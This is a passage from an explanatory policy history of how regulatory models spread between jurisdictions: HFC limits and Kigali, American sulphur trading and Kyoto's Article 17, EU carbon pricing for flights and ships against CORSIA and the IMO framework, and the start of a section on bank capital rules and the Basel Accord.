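Many firms replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine and do not deplete ozone but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2014 the European Union adopted a schedule that cuts the HFCs sold on its market to 21 per cent of the 2009–2012 average by 2030. In July 2015 the EPA prohibited certain HFCs in some aerosols, foams, car air conditioners and shop refrigerators. In October 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol adopted the Kigali Amendment, under which most developed countries reduce HFCs by 85 per cent by 2036 and developing countries start later. The European schedule's resemblance to Kigali, though closer than that of either CFC rule to the protocol, is weak evidence of influence. Both apply the protocol's own method of shrinking limits on supply, and the United States, Canada and Mexico had already proposed an HFC phase-down under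 the protocol in 2009. In 2017 a federal appeals court struck down much of the EPA's rule because the agency had relied on a law written for ozone-depleting chemicals. Congress gave the EPA new authority in December 2020 with the American Innovation and Manufacturing Act, which set the same 85 per cent cut by 2036, and the Senate approved Kigali in 2022. The act limits American supply to 60 per cent of its baseline through 2028 and to 30 per cent from 2029. The EPA added restrictions on particular products in 2023, and in autumn 2025 it proposed to relax several of their deadlines.

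## American sulphur trading and the Kyoto Protocol

The United States applied an idea much like the Montreal Protocol's limit on total supply to sulphur dioxide, the gas from burning coal that causes most acid rain. In 1990 Congress capped power plants' total emissions and let their owners buy and sell the right to emit. Seven years later, American diplomats used the results to argue that industrial countries should trade greenhouse gas emissions in the same way. They got an article on trading into the Kyoto Protocol, but the United States later abandoned the treaty.

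### A ceiling, allowances and a fine

Earlier American pollution rules mostly told plants what equipment to install, or set one emission rate for a whole class of plants. The Acid Rain Program, part of the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, set a total and left the method to the companies. Schmalensee and Stavins (2012), in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System*, describe how it began in 1995 with the 263 dirtiest coal-fired generating units. In 2000 it grew to about 3,200 units under a cap of 8.95 million tons a year, half the 1980 level. Each year worked as follows:

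1. The government gave every plant a number of allowances free of charge, each good for one ton of sulphur dioxide.
2. Instruments measured the plant's emissions continuously.
3. Owners could sell allowances they did not need, buy more, or save them for later years.
4. At the end of the year, an owner needed one allowance for each ton emitted. Anyone who fell short owed $2,000 for every missing ton and had to make up the excess the following year.

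The fine was automatic and cost many times more than an allowance, so no company had a reason to prefer it.

Suppose two plants must each cut emissions by 10 tons, and cutting a ton costs $100 at the first plant and $300 at the second. If each makes its own cuts, the total cost is 10 × $100 + 10 × $300 = $4,000. If the first plant cuts all 20 tons, the same reduction costs $2,000. With trading, the first plant can make all the cuts and sell its ten spare allowances to the second for, say, $200 each. It spends $2,000 on cuts and earns $2,000 from the sale, so its net cost is zero instead of $1,000. The second plant pays $2,000 instead of $3,000. The regulator does not need to know either plant's costs.

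Trading saves money only because the two plants have different costs of cutting emissions. If both could cut a ton for $200, trading would save nothing. The savings in one market are therefore a poor guide to the savings in another, unless costs differ as much there and the rules can be enforced equally well.

### What the results showed

Before the programme started, forecasters expected removing a ton to cost between $500 and $1,500. By July 1997 it cost about $87, according to *Greenhouse Gas Emissions Trading* (1997) from the Center for Clean Air Policy, which had helped to design the programme. Brookings' *Winners and Sinners on Global Warming* gives forecasts of $400 to $1,000 and actual costs of $100 to $200. On either set of figures, the actual cost was no more than half the lowest forecast.

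The Center for Clean Air Policy reported in 1997 that no company had yet exceeded its allowances, and Schmalensee and Stavins put compliance over the longer run at nearly 100 per cent. Power-plant emissions fell by 36 per cent, from 15.9 million tons in 1990 to 10.2 million in 2004, while coal-fired electricity generation rose by a quarter. Negotiators at Kyoto had only the first two years of this record, when the programme covered only the dirtiest plants.

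The market also produced a new kind of evidence of feasibility. Schmalensee and Stavins point out that the allowance price let regulators see instantly, for the first time, what it cost to remove one more ton. The aerosol ban had produced no such number. Brandt's model lacks a means of verification, and a public market price comes close to providing one.

But part of the low price was due to railway deregulation rather than trading. Congress loosened its control of freight railways in 1976 and 1980, and by 1993 the average rate for hauling coal from the Powder River Basin in Wyoming and Montana to Midwestern generators had fallen by more than half. This coal is cheap to mine and low in sulphur. Emissions from the plants in the programme fell between 1985 and 1993, before any of them needed an allowance. Schmalensee and Stavins attribute about one-third of the early emission cuts to the railways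 and two-thirds to the programme.

It is harder to say how much money trading saved. Schmalensee and Stavins give a range of 15 to 90 per cent, depending on the years and the conventional rule used for comparison. Cheap western coal would have lowered the cost of a conventional rule too, so trading saved less than a simple comparison with the forecasts suggests. But a law requiring every plant to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the exhaust gas, might have stopped companies from using that coal to comply. Of the 263 original units, 52 per cent complied mainly by switching or blending coal, and they made 59 per cent of the cuts. Scrubbers at about a tenth of the units accounted for another 28 per cent.

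Most of the expected saving came from trades between plants with the same owner, which did not require a national market, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Global Climate Change*, a 1999 analysis for Congress. Few companies had by then traded across state lines. The programme was therefore good evidence that a cap with flexible compliance works, but much weaker evidence about trading between unrelated parties, which was what the United States wanted countries to do.

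### From two plants to two countries

The United States formally proposed emissions trading at the climate talks in Geneva in July 1996. Timothy Wirth, the under-secretary of state for global affairs, announced that the country would accept a binding target if governments could choose how to meet it. "It is the target that should be binding, not the individual measures," he said, according to the Inter Press Service. The European Union wanted the treaty to require common policies as well, so trading was an alternative to the European plan from the start.

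The argument from acid rain depended on treating countries like power plants. The Center for Clean Air Policy's 1997 paper first showed how two electricity companies could save money by trading, then described the sulphur programme, and then did the same calculation for two countries. Each country must return its emissions to 100 million tonnes of carbon. One can do so at no net cost by improving efficiency, while the other would have to spend $1.2 billion. Trading cuts the combined cost to $400 million. The arithmetic is sound, but the paper also proposed an international authority to issue allowances and record trades, inspection teams, and a ban on trading by countries without tough domestic penalties. Congress had not needed to create anything like this above the federal level for the sulphur programme.

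President Clinton cited the success of American sulphur trading on 22 October 1997, in the speech that gave his negotiators their instructions for Kyoto. According to the White House's *Remarks by the President on Global Climate Change* (1997), he said that acid rain trading was 40 per cent ahead of schedule and cost less than half of even the most optimistic projections. He listed it with car exhaust, vinyl chloride, leaded petrol and CFCs as cases in which industry had predicted ruin. Clinton had already praised sulphur trading in a speech on 6 October, which appears in the Government Publishing Office's *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1997).

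The same plan delayed a domestic carbon market until the country had "a decade of experience". The United States was therefore asking others to trade in gases that it did not yet limit at home. The CFC delegates of 1984 could at least point to a rule for the chemicals under discussion. American negotiators in 1997 had evidence about a method of regulation, but that evidence could not show what cutting carbon dioxide would cost.

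Stuart Eizenstat, who led the American delegation at Kyoto, spoke more openly about the connection after the deal was done. Asked about trading at a press conference, he cited the "unbelievably dramatic" results of the lead and sulphur programmes and added, "what we're doing is globalizing it". The Planning Report published the transcript as *Under Secretary of State Eizenstat on New Kyoto Climate Protocol* (1997). State Department talking points that the National Security Archive later published likewise described a free-market approach "pioneered in the U.S." These statements show that American officials cited the rule, but all of them come from the government that made it.

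### Why the European Union and developing countries resisted

Opponents rarely disputed the American results but doubted that they applied to a treaty. Espen Ronneberg, a delegate of the Marshall Islands, conceded in a 1998 interview that "the acid rain analogy may work in the US", and that a similar scheme might even work there for carbon dioxide (India Environment Portal, *Who wants what, and how?*, 1998). But the talks had produced no compliance procedures or penalties that could apply to countries.

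The Congressional Research Service similarly concluded that the sulphur programme offered "little guidance" for a world market. The programme covered one pollutant from about 3,000 large stationary sources in one country, and power plants produced two-thirds of American sulphur dioxide. Kyoto covered six gases from millions of sources, and power plants accounted for only 29 per cent of American emissions of those gases. Trade between states was the most ambitious form of trading under the American programme, but economists used it only as the baseline for measuring the gains from international trade.

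European governments also feared that rich countries would buy allowances instead of cutting emissions at home. They objected to surplus allowances too, which delegates called "hot air". Emissions in Russia and Ukraine had collapsed with their economies after 1990, so a target based on that year would give both countries spare allowances to sell without any effort to cut emissions.

The sulphur results could not be used to answer this objection, as a small example shows. Suppose country R and country U each have a target of 100. R's factories have closed, and it will emit 70 whatever its government does. U would emit 130 without a climate policy. If the countries cannot trade, U must cut to 100, and the total is 170. If they can trade, U buys R's 30 spare allowances and cuts nothing, and the total is 200. Trading between the two power plants did not raise total emissions, but here it adds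 30. The Acid Rain Program had a mild version of this problem, because cheap rail freight led some plants to make cuts they would have made without the program. But Congress had set the cap far enough below existing emissions that the total still fell.

The Clinton administration assumed in its analysis that, with trading among industrial countries, the United States would buy 61 per cent of its required reduction abroad. Cheap Russian allowances would lower the cost of these purchases, so American officials had a reason to oppose limits on hot air apart from the merits of trading.

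Developing countries objected to the principle as well. *Tracing the Origins of the Kyoto Protocol* (Depledge 2000), a drafting history for the United Nations, records a submission in which the G-77 and China, the main bloc of developing countries, argued that trading implied the creation of "emission rights", went beyond the mandate for the talks, and would turn a duty to reduce pollution into a commercial transaction. Kenya wanted no trading in the protocol until the treaty's scientific body had considered it and somebody had demonstrated its environmental benefits. Kenya's request for evidence about greenhouse gases was fair, since no country was yet trading them.

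Eizenstat said American officials had sent about half a dozen missions to China in 1997 to discuss trading and joint projects, but had found the Chinese "very strong opponents".

### What Article 17 took

Delegates took up emissions trading at about 3.30 in the morning on the last night of the Kyoto talks. Some 50 of them spoke, many from developing countries, and many wanted more study. Raúl Estrada-Oyuela, the Argentine chairman, warned that the issue "could blow up the whole protocol" and suspended the meeting. He returned with a short separate article that allowed trading in principle and left the rules to a later conference of all the parties to the parent convention, where developing countries would have a say. The written draft began with the permission to trade, but Estrada read the sentences out in the other order, so the adopted text begins with the provision that the conference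 will set the rules.

The Americans had bargaining power as well as evidence. Susan Wickwire of the State Department drafted the cable that reported the outcome to American embassies. According to Wickwire (1997), in *Climate Change*, trading was a "critical factor" in the American decision to accept a stricter target. The United States had arrived offering to return its emissions to 1990 levels and left promising to cut them to 7 per cent below those levels, although the real difference was small because of new accounting for forests and other gases. It had also discussed a trading group with Russia, Japan, Canada and others, partly for "leverage against the EU". Other industrial countries wanted the largest emitter in the treaty, and trading was one of the concessions they made to bring it in.

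Article 17 resembles the Acid Rain Program only in outline:

| | Acid Rain Program | Kyoto Protocol as adopted in 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | One national cap on sulphur dioxide | A separate target for each industrial country, covering six gases |
| Who trades | Power companies | Countries with targets |
| Measurement | Continuous monitoring under federal law | Rules for verification and reporting left to a later conference |
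| Penalty | $2,000 a ton, and the excess made up the next year | None yet |
| Own cuts | No minimum | Trading "supplemental" to domestic action, with no number |

American delegates had proposed that a country exceeding its target automatically lose the same number of tons from its next allowance, much as American power companies did under the sulphur program. Wickwire reported that the proposal failed. The protocol therefore included tradable allowances but not the enforcement that had produced near-perfect compliance in the American program.

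The opponents also got only part of what they wanted. Negotiators dropped a European clause against selling past reductions and wording that made domestic policy the "main means" of meeting targets. They kept only the requirement that trading be "supplemental" to domestic action. In later talks, the European Union tried to define "supplemental" as no more than half of a country's effort.

Depledge's account of Article 17 mentions no reluctant delegation that agreed to trading because of the sulphur results. The United States probably wanted trading so badly because of its own experience, but its leverage better explains why other countries accepted it.

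### The country that supplied the evidence leaves

In July 1997, before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd of West Virginia and Chuck Hagel of Nebraska. The Byrd-Hagel resolution said that the United States should not sign a climate treaty that bound industrial countries without new commitments from developing ones in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. Yet the mandate for the talks, which governments had agreed in Berlin in 1995, ruled out new commitments for developing countries. *Senate Report 105-54* lists China, Brazil, Mexico and India among the countries exempted. At Kyoto, China, India and others defeated a clause that would have let developing countries volunteer for binding limits.

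The Senate did not object to trading itself. Byrd, who represented a coal state, praised the negotiators for obtaining it, according to the National Environmental Trust's *Kyoto Press & Field Briefing #11* (1997). But trading could not meet Byrd's condition about developing countries, and opponents of the treaty also disputed the savings that trading was supposed to bring. In *Market-Based Chimera*, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that campaigns against regulation, attacked the administration for using the acid rain programme to justify a cost estimate of no more than $12 billion a year. That estimate was vulnerable because it assumed a well-designed international market, which other governments were trying to restrict. In November 2000, Clinton told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that limits on trading would be "a real killer for us politically", according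 to transcripts described in Scientific American's *How Clinton and Blair Talked about Global Warming*.

President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001, citing the Senate vote and serious harm to the economy. Sunstein, in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, attributes the decision to national costs and benefits. Influential estimates suggested that the United States would lose by complying with Kyoto even if every other country complied, but would have gained from complying with the Montreal Protocol even if no other country did. The same reasoning applies to sulphur. Schmalensee and Stavins report annual benefits of $59 billion to $116 billion from the Acid Rain Program, against costs of $0.5 billion to $2 billion, and more than 95 per cent of the benefits come from better health as people breathe fewer fine particles. Most of those people are Americans. The benefits of cutting carbon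 dioxide are spread across the world, so a cheap method was not enough to make the cut worthwhile for one country.

Mideksa treats the Byrd-Hagel resolution as a commitment to cut emissions only slightly, which also signals to other countries that cutting is expensive. On this reading, the United States contradicted itself, because its diplomats had spent two years telling other governments that trading would make the targets cheap to meet, and its president then rejected the targets as too costly.

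Other governments finished the protocol's rules without the United States at Marrakesh in November 2001. They agreed that a country exceeding its target would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next allowance for every excess tonne. This was the penalty the Americans had proposed at Kyoto, plus an extra 0.3 tonnes.

The European Union then adopted its own trading law in 2003. Its Emissions Trading System opened in January 2005 with about 11,000 power stations and factories. The first version almost exactly matched the conditions under which the American evidence applied. It dealt with one gas, carbon dioxide, from large fixed sources that officials could monitor, and courts could make companies obey. A company without enough allowances paid €40 a tonne at first, later €100, and still had to supply the missing allowances. The 1997 objections about six gases and sovereign states therefore largely did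 not apply.

Schmalensee and Stavins describe the European system as the most prominent result of the American programme's influence. That is plausible, and Europe's change of position is better evidence of persuasion than anything that happened at Kyoto, because the United States could no longer demand trading. But Europe also had other reasons to adopt trading. It had promised to cut its emissions by 8 per cent, and an earlier proposal for a carbon tax had failed because tax laws needed the consent of every member state, whereas trading could pass by a majority.

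Despite the American example, EU member states handed out more allowances than their industries needed in the first three years, and the price of an allowance fell almost to zero in 2007. Even so, the market was the largest of its kind until China opened a national one in 2021, and the Union has extended it to aircraft and ships.

The American sulphur market meanwhile collapsed. Allowances cost more than $1,200 in 2005, when companies expected a tighter cap. In July 2008 a federal court struck down the rule that would have tightened it, and the price dropped from $315 to $115 in a day. New rules then restricted trade between states, and at the 2012 auction an allowance sold for 56 cents. Emissions had fallen to 5.1 million tons by 2010, far below the cap, so the programme had met its main goal. But by 2012 the market was a much less attractive model for European officials than it had been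 when Clinton praised it in 1997. A bill for an American carbon market passed the House of Representatives in 2009 and failed in the Senate a year later.

Kyoto's last round of targets ended in 2020. As of 2026, governments trade emission reductions mainly through bilateral deals under Article 6 of the 2015 Paris Agreement, which lets each country set its own target and has no common cap.

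## European carbon prices for aircraft and ships, and the UN's own schemes

At Kyoto, governments left emissions from international flights and voyages out of their national targets and agreed that industrial countries would address them through two UN agencies, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) and the International Maritime Organization (IMO). Ten years later, neither agency had limited those emissions. The European Union then decided to bring flights into its carbon market, the Emissions Trading System (ETS), and it added ships in 2024. Both agencies went on to draft global schemes. The European rules influenced those schemes mainly as leverage, because other governments wanted to avoid the European charge and showed little interest in how much it cost.

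### A charge for the whole flight

The 2008 aviation law took effect in January 2012 and covered nearly every flight that took off from or landed at an airport in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), whatever the airline's nationality. The airline needed one allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide it emitted between take-off and landing, including over other countries and the open sea. US airlines cited a flight from San Francisco to London, which produces only about 9 per cent of its emissions in European airspace. An airline short of allowances owed €100 for each tonne not covered, the same as a factory, and could eventually lose its right to fly to Europe.

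This rule was extraterritorial, meaning it bound foreign firms for conduct abroad as a condition of market access. The Union also allowed for equivalence, which means treating one jurisdiction's rule as satisfying another's. If a country took its own steps to limit emissions from flights to Europe, the European Commission could exempt arrivals from that country.

The charge was small at first, so cost alone cannot explain the reaction. Airlines received 85 per cent of the 2012 allowances free, and an allowance cost about €7. For a flight emitting 142 tonnes, an airline that received its full free share would have bought about 21 allowances for roughly €150, less than the price of one long-haul ticket.

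### Retaliation and retreat

Three American airlines and their trade association had already sued in London in 2009, and the English court referred the case to the EU's Court of Justice. The airlines argued that the Union was regulating conduct in other countries' airspace, in breach of the 1944 Chicago Convention on civil aviation, and taxing fuel that an air transport agreement with the United States exempted. The Court rejected both arguments in December 2011. It held that the convention did not bind the Union, which had never joined it, and that the law applied only to aircraft present at a European airport. It also held that the allowances were not a fuel tax, because their price depended on the market.

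The judgment settled the matter only under European law. In 2007 ICAO's members had asked each other not to include foreign airlines in emissions trading without the consent of those airlines' governments, but the European states formally refused to accept this request. In February 2012 China barred its airlines from taking part in the ETS, or raising fares because of it, without official permission. Later that month 23 governments met in Moscow and signed a list of possible countermeasures, including extra charges on European airlines. Airbus's parent company complained that the Chinese government was holding up aircraft orders worth about $12 billion.

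The US Congress passed the European Union Emissions Trading Scheme Prohibition Act, which let the transport secretary bar American airlines from complying and told officials to protect the airlines from penalties. On 12 November 2012 the European Commission proposed to "stop the clock" by suspending the charge on flights to and from the rest of the world. President Obama still signed the act two weeks later. Flights within the European Economic Area stayed in the system, and the EU has extended the suspension several times since.

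By then the rule had produced some evidence that it could be administered. In May 2012 the Commission said that only ten airlines, eight Chinese and two Indian, had failed to report their emissions. Foreign carriers could evidently measure their fuel use and complete the reports. This did not settle whether the Union had the right to require the reports, which the carriers' governments disputed.

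### What ICAO adopted

ICAO's members agreed in 2013 to design a global scheme, and in October 2016 they adopted the Carbon Offsetting and Reduction Scheme for International Aviation (CORSIA). Airlines offset part of their emissions by paying for reductions elsewhere, through projects such as forest protection or cleaner cooking stoves. The scheme does not cap emissions. It applies to a route only if the countries at both ends take part. Participation is voluntary through 2026 and compulsory for the larger aviation states from 2027.

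An airline's obligation for a year is

its emissions on covered routes × (E − 0.85 × E₂₀₁₉) / E,

where E is the whole sector's emissions on those routes in that year and E₂₀₁₉ the figure for 2019. If the sector is exactly back at its 2019 level, the fraction is 15 per cent. If it has grown 10 per cent beyond that, the fraction is about 23 per cent. From 2033 a small part of the obligation will depend on the airline's own growth.

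Two of the methods CORSIA gives airlines for recording a flight's fuel use, Method A and Method B, come from the EU's monitoring rules under the same names. So the ETS was a template for CORSIA's record-keeping, but the duty to offset growth in emissions came from elsewhere.

### One flight under both schemes

Suppose an airliner burns 45 tonnes of fuel flying from Frankfurt to Dubai. Each tonne produces about 3.16 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the flight emits about 142 tonnes. An EU allowance cost about €80 in July 2026, according to *What new EU rules mean for the aviation industry*, an ALS newsletter that an air-freight company republished. For CORSIA, assume that the sector is back at its 2019 level and that an offset unit costs €15. The fuel burn and the offset price are illustrative.

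| | EU ETS, if it applied in full | CORSIA |
|---|---|---|
| Tonnes the airline must cover | 142 | 21 |
| Price per tonne | €80 | €15 |
| Charge for the flight | about €11,400 | about €320 |
| Charge per passenger, with 300 on board | €38 | about €1 |
| Saving from emitting one tonne less | €80 | about €2 |

The result depends little on the assumed offset price. Even if a CORSIA unit cost as much as an EU allowance, the airline would pay only 15 per cent of the European charge. The last line matters most for the climate because it determines whether a more efficient aircraft or a cleaner fuel is worth buying.

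Today this flight pays nothing under the ETS because of the suspension. Under the 2008 law the return leg would have needed allowances too.

CORSIA has not yet collected anything either. The pandemic cut emissions so much that airlines owed no offsets for 2021 to 2023, and they have until 31 January 2028 to hand in units for 2024 to 2026. *CORSIA at a crossroads* (Barata, Ramirez and Piris-Cabezas, 2026) cites ICAO's forecast that airlines will need 100 to 150 million units for those three years. By July 2026 only about 41 million eligible units existed, mainly because the countries hosting the projects had been slow to authorise them. After ten years, CORSIA therefore has no compliance record that anyone could cite in a later negotiation.

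### The Commission's review of CORSIA

When the Union last extended the suspension, in 2023, it required the Commission to report by July 2026 on whether ICAO had strengthened CORSIA in line with the Paris Agreement and whether participating countries accounted for more than 70 per cent of international aviation emissions. If the findings were negative, the Commission had to propose extending the ETS to departing flights "as appropriate", according to the law firm Beveridge & Diamond's *European Commission Proposes to Extend EU ETS to International Flights Beyond Europe*.

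On 17 July 2026 the Commission concluded that countries had not met the conditions and that CORSIA "has not been strengthened", according to GreenAir News. Its conclusion on participation may soon change. ICAO's *CORSIA Newsletter* (2026) lists 134 participating states from 2027, up from 88 in 2021, and the airlines' association IATA (2026) expects the scheme to cover about 85 per cent of emissions once several large economies join. But more members would not raise the price or change the baseline, which lets airlines emit 85 per cent of their 2019 total without paying.

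The Commission's remedy was much narrower than the 2008 law. From 2029, the ETS would cover flights leaving the European Economic Area for airports within 5,000 kilometres of Frankfurt. That radius includes Dubai and Istanbul but no airport in the United States or China. Airlines could deduct what they spend on CORSIA, so the airline in the example would pay about €11,100 under the ETS on top of €320 for offsets. In 2032 the Commission would review CORSIA again and either withdraw the charge or consider extending it to all departures.

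In *What the 2026 ETS review means for transport*, the campaign group Transport & Environment welcomes the radius as a way to reduce the risk of retaliation and estimates that it would cover about 59 per cent of emissions from departing flights. The head of another group, Opportunity Green, complained that the Commission had "given in to bullies", because the charge would apply to routes to North Africa but not to the longest and most polluting ones.

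The United States objected to the plan even though it left out American airports. The US Department of Transportation told Reuters that it was "deeply concerned" and would take steps to protect American consumers and businesses if needed. Saudi Arabia and Qatar, whose hubs fall within the radius, opposed the plan at an ICAO meeting in November, according to the German trade press report *Ausweitung des EU-Emissionshandels stößt bei ICAO-Versammlung auf Widerstand*.

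Opponents can now argue, as they could not in 2012, that a global scheme already exists. ICAO (2026) warned that a unilateral expansion would undermine the only globally harmonised measure and charge airlines twice for the same emissions. European airlines and airports made a similar case in a letter to the Commission, Destination 2050's *2026 EU ETS revision for aviation* (2026), and predicted a stronger backlash than the first. Some EU governments agree, and in a note to the Council of the EU (2026) they defended the division between the ETS inside Europe and CORSIA outside it as a "carefully calibrated balance". Parliament and the member states aim to agree on the new law in the first quarter of 2027, but the existing suspension runs out on 31 December 2026.

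### Ships pay for half the voyage

The Union was more cautious when it extended its carbon price to ships of 5,000 gross tonnes and above in January 2024. Shipowners need allowances for all emissions at European ports and on voyages between them, but for only half the emissions of a voyage between a European port and a foreign one. The Union leaves the other half for the foreign country to price if it wishes.

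Shipowners pay for 40 per cent of their covered emissions for 2024, 70 per cent for 2025 and all of them from 2026. If a container ship emits 10,000 tonnes a year between Rotterdam and Singapore, the system covers half of those emissions, or 5,000 tonnes. The ship needed 2,000 allowances for 2024 and 3,500 for 2025, and will need 5,000 for 2026. At €80 each, its annual bill rises from €160,000 to €400,000.

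Since January 2025, a separate regulation, FuelEU Maritime, has limited the greenhouse gases released per unit of energy a ship uses. It counts emissions from producing the fuel as well as from burning it. The limit is now 2 per cent below a 2020 reference value, and will be 6 per cent below it from 2030 and 80 per cent from 2050. Shipowners can meet the limit by using cleaner fuel, pooling with other ships or paying a penalty.

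Neither rule provoked a reaction like that of 2012, and no government ordered its shipping lines to disobey. Charging for only half the voyage and starting gradually probably helped. Shipowners also hoped the IMO would replace the rules.

### The Net-Zero Framework

IMO members approved a draft of that replacement, the Net-Zero Framework, in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, after the American delegation had walked out of the talks. The framework set two yearly targets for the greenhouse gas intensity of a ship's fuel, a lenient one and a strict one. A ship that met only the lenient target would buy "remedial units" at $100 a tonne for its emissions above the strict one. A ship that missed both would also pay $380 a tonne for its emissions above the lenient one. The money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries.

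Much of the IMO's rule resembles FuelEU. Both measure grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per megajoule, include emissions from producing the fuel, and apply to ships starting at 5,000 tonnes. For 2030, the IMO's lenient target works out at about 85.8 grams and the European limit at about 85.7. By 2035 the IMO figure would be far stricter, at about 65 grams against 78. European governments had proposed a global fuel standard at the IMO while FuelEU was still going through their own parliament, so they were drafting the two side by side rather than presenting a finished European rule for others to examine and adopt.

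Members met again in October 2025 to vote on formally adopting the framework. A week earlier, three American cabinet secretaries had threatened governments that supported it with port fees, visa restrictions and sanctions on officials. Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49.

The threats worked in the same way as European leverage, in the opposite direction. In the opening section's worked example, a penalty M for staying out lowered country B's threshold for signing to 0.4, so B signed with a belief of 0.47 that costs were low. If another state can impose a penalty R for signing, the threshold becomes

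(L − M + R) / (G + L),

where G and L are again B's gain if costs are low and its loss if they are high. An R of 0.3 raises the threshold to 0.55, and B stays out without having changed its mind about anything.

The framework survived a round of talks in September 2026 "largely intact" (Schuler, 2026, *IMO Net-Zero Framework Holds Ground After Latest Round of Climate Talks*). In the following weeks, several delegations began to argue that mandatory payments fell outside the IMO convention that the framework would amend (Ship & Bunker, 2026, *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week*). The IMO's environment committee met in London from 30 November to 4 December and spent the day reserved for the adoption vote on further negotiations. The IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended this choice, saying that forcing a decision could make it harder to agree on the guidelines and certification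 that the rules would need (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*).

Members approved an outline for a weaker text instead. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes three main changes:

- A single target replaces the two at first, and splits into two at a date that members have yet to choose.
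- A ship that misses its target could invest in projects to clean up shipping, possibly for a profit, instead of paying into the fund. The idea came from a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia and Iraq.
- The rules would enter into force in 2029 rather than 2027, and ships would have to comply from 2030.

The outline contains no new figures for the targets, and talks on it resume in April 2027. Most members, including the EU, China and Brazil, still supported the original framework. Pacific island states had asked for a flat levy on emissions before accepting that framework as a compromise.

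### Evidence or threat

European results could hardly have influenced the IMO vote of April 2025. FuelEU was three months old, and shipowners did not have to hand in their first allowances until 30 September that year, two weeks before the October session. By December 2026 they had done this twice and had settled their first year under FuelEU, so delegates could have asked what compliance cost and whether owners had cheated. But the disputes that Carbon Brief and Ship & Bunker report from London were about legal authority, the number of targets, and who would control the money.

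The Commission does use this record, but in addressing the Union's own legislators. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) reports that the monitoring system for ships incorporated the changes of 2023 without losing data quality. It also acknowledges that container lines can avoid part of the charge by stopping at a port just outside the Union, since the ship then pays for a short voyage instead of a long one. The Commission wants to disregard stops at more of these ports, including any suitable one within 150 nautical miles. A worldwide rule would remove most of this leakage, so this flaw in regional pricing supports the case for a global price.

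The proposal also says that the ETS and the Union's carbon charge on imports helped persuade many other countries to price carbon. Crediting the two together makes it hard to separate the effect of evidence from the ETS from the effect of pressure from the import charge, because an exporter facing the charge has a reason to want a carbon price at home even if it has learned nothing from the ETS.

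Shipowners see the European rules as a burden and want them removed. After the December session, Thomas Kazakos, head of the International Chamber of Shipping, said that an IMO measure must replace unilateral carbon pricing so that ships do not pay several times for the same emissions, according to Ship & Bunker's *ICS Expresses Disappointment Over Lack of Deal on Net-Zero Framework* (2026). His statement shows that the European rules give leverage over an industry that would have to pay under either system, but not whether the industry can afford to.

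### Did the pressure help?

The case that European carbon pricing influenced the UN's schemes is strongest for aviation. ICAO had discussed emissions since Kyoto without agreeing on a charge, but its members agreed to design one less than a year after the Union suspended its own charge on flights into and out of Europe. Barata and colleagues, who work for the Environmental Defense Fund and support the resulting scheme, CORSIA, think it exists in part because of the Union's 2008 law. This is plausible because the law changed what would happen if ICAO failed to agree. Airlines would previously have paid nothing, but now the European charge might return, and they preferred one cheap scheme to several expensive ones. ICAO credits the Union with an "instrumental role" in building the consensus for CORSIA, though it wrote this while urging the Union not to go further.

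The same pressure could also have made the result weaker. Governments that negotiate to escape a charge want the cheapest scheme that will replace it, and CORSIA charges a small fraction of what the European law would have. The quarrel over jurisdiction also gave China, India and the United States a common position on sovereignty when they agreed on little else about emissions. But it is not clear that a stronger scheme was possible. ICAO's record before 2008 suggests that without the European law, a scheme would have come later or not at all.

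European pressure is a poor explanation for the delay in shipping. The United States and Saudi Arabia objected to any compulsory carbon price, including one that might have replaced Europe's, and the United States proposed a voluntary reward scheme to the IMO instead. The European charge applies only to ships that call at European ports, so it gives an oil exporter that sells mostly to Asia little reason to prefer a global price. The American threats applied to almost any country that trades with the United States.

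The Union has also made its offer less attractive. From 2012 it fully exempted long flights in return for a global scheme, and in 2026 it proposed to withdraw part of that exemption because the scheme was too weak. For ships, the Commission promises only to consider a deduction for emissions that an IMO measure has "effectively priced", so a shipowner could pay under both systems. There are good environmental reasons for this, since a full exemption would reward the weakest text that members could agree on. But governments can no longer be sure that accepting a global carbon price will free their airlines and shipowners from the European one.

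## American and British bank capital rules and the first Basel Accord

International banks object to costs that only their own government imposes. In January 1987 American and British regulators tried to avoid this objection by proposing one capital rule for the banks of both countries and inviting other governments to follow. Eighteen months later, regulators from twelve countries agreed on a version of it, the first Basel Accord. Members of the committee that wrote the accord committed to putting its terms into their national rules by the end of 1992, because the accord is not a treaty and the committee cannot make law.

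### What capital does

A bank lends out money that it has mostly borrowed, largely from depositors. The rest of its funds are capital, which in its simplest form is shareholders' money plus profits the bank has kept. Losses come out of capital first, so a bank with $100 of loans and $5 of capital can lose $5 before it owes more than it owns.

Regulators want banks to hold more capital because a bank's failure hurts depositors, other banks and often taxpayers, as well as its owners. Caesar's *Capital-Based Regulation and U.S. Banking Reform* compares capital to the deductible on an insurance policy. Where the state insures deposits, the bank's owners take the first losses, and the insurance fund pays only after their capital runs out.

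Shareholders tend to want their bank to hold less capital, because the same profit is then a higher return on their money. *Resolving the regulator's dilemma* (Kapstein 1989) gives the example of two banks with $100 of assets each, one with $5 of capital and the other with $2.50. If the shareholders of both want a 50 per cent return, the first bank has to earn $2.50 on its assets and the second only $1.25. A 50 per cent return is unrealistic, but at 10 per cent the first bank still has to earn twice as much. The bank with less capital can therefore charge less for the same loan and give its shareholders the same return.

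A country that raises its capital requirement makes borrowing from its banks more expensive than borrowing from their foreign competitors. Some customers will then borrow from foreign banks that hold less capital. This shift, called leakage, can make the country's own banks sounder but the banking system as a whole riskier.

### Two ways of measuring the same thing

The Bank of England had calculated a "risk asset ratio" for its banks since 1980. It multiplied each asset by a weight that reflected its riskiness, added up the results and compared the bank's capital with that total. The weights reached 150 or 200 per cent for property and a few other kinds of business. The Bank set a separate ratio for each bank.

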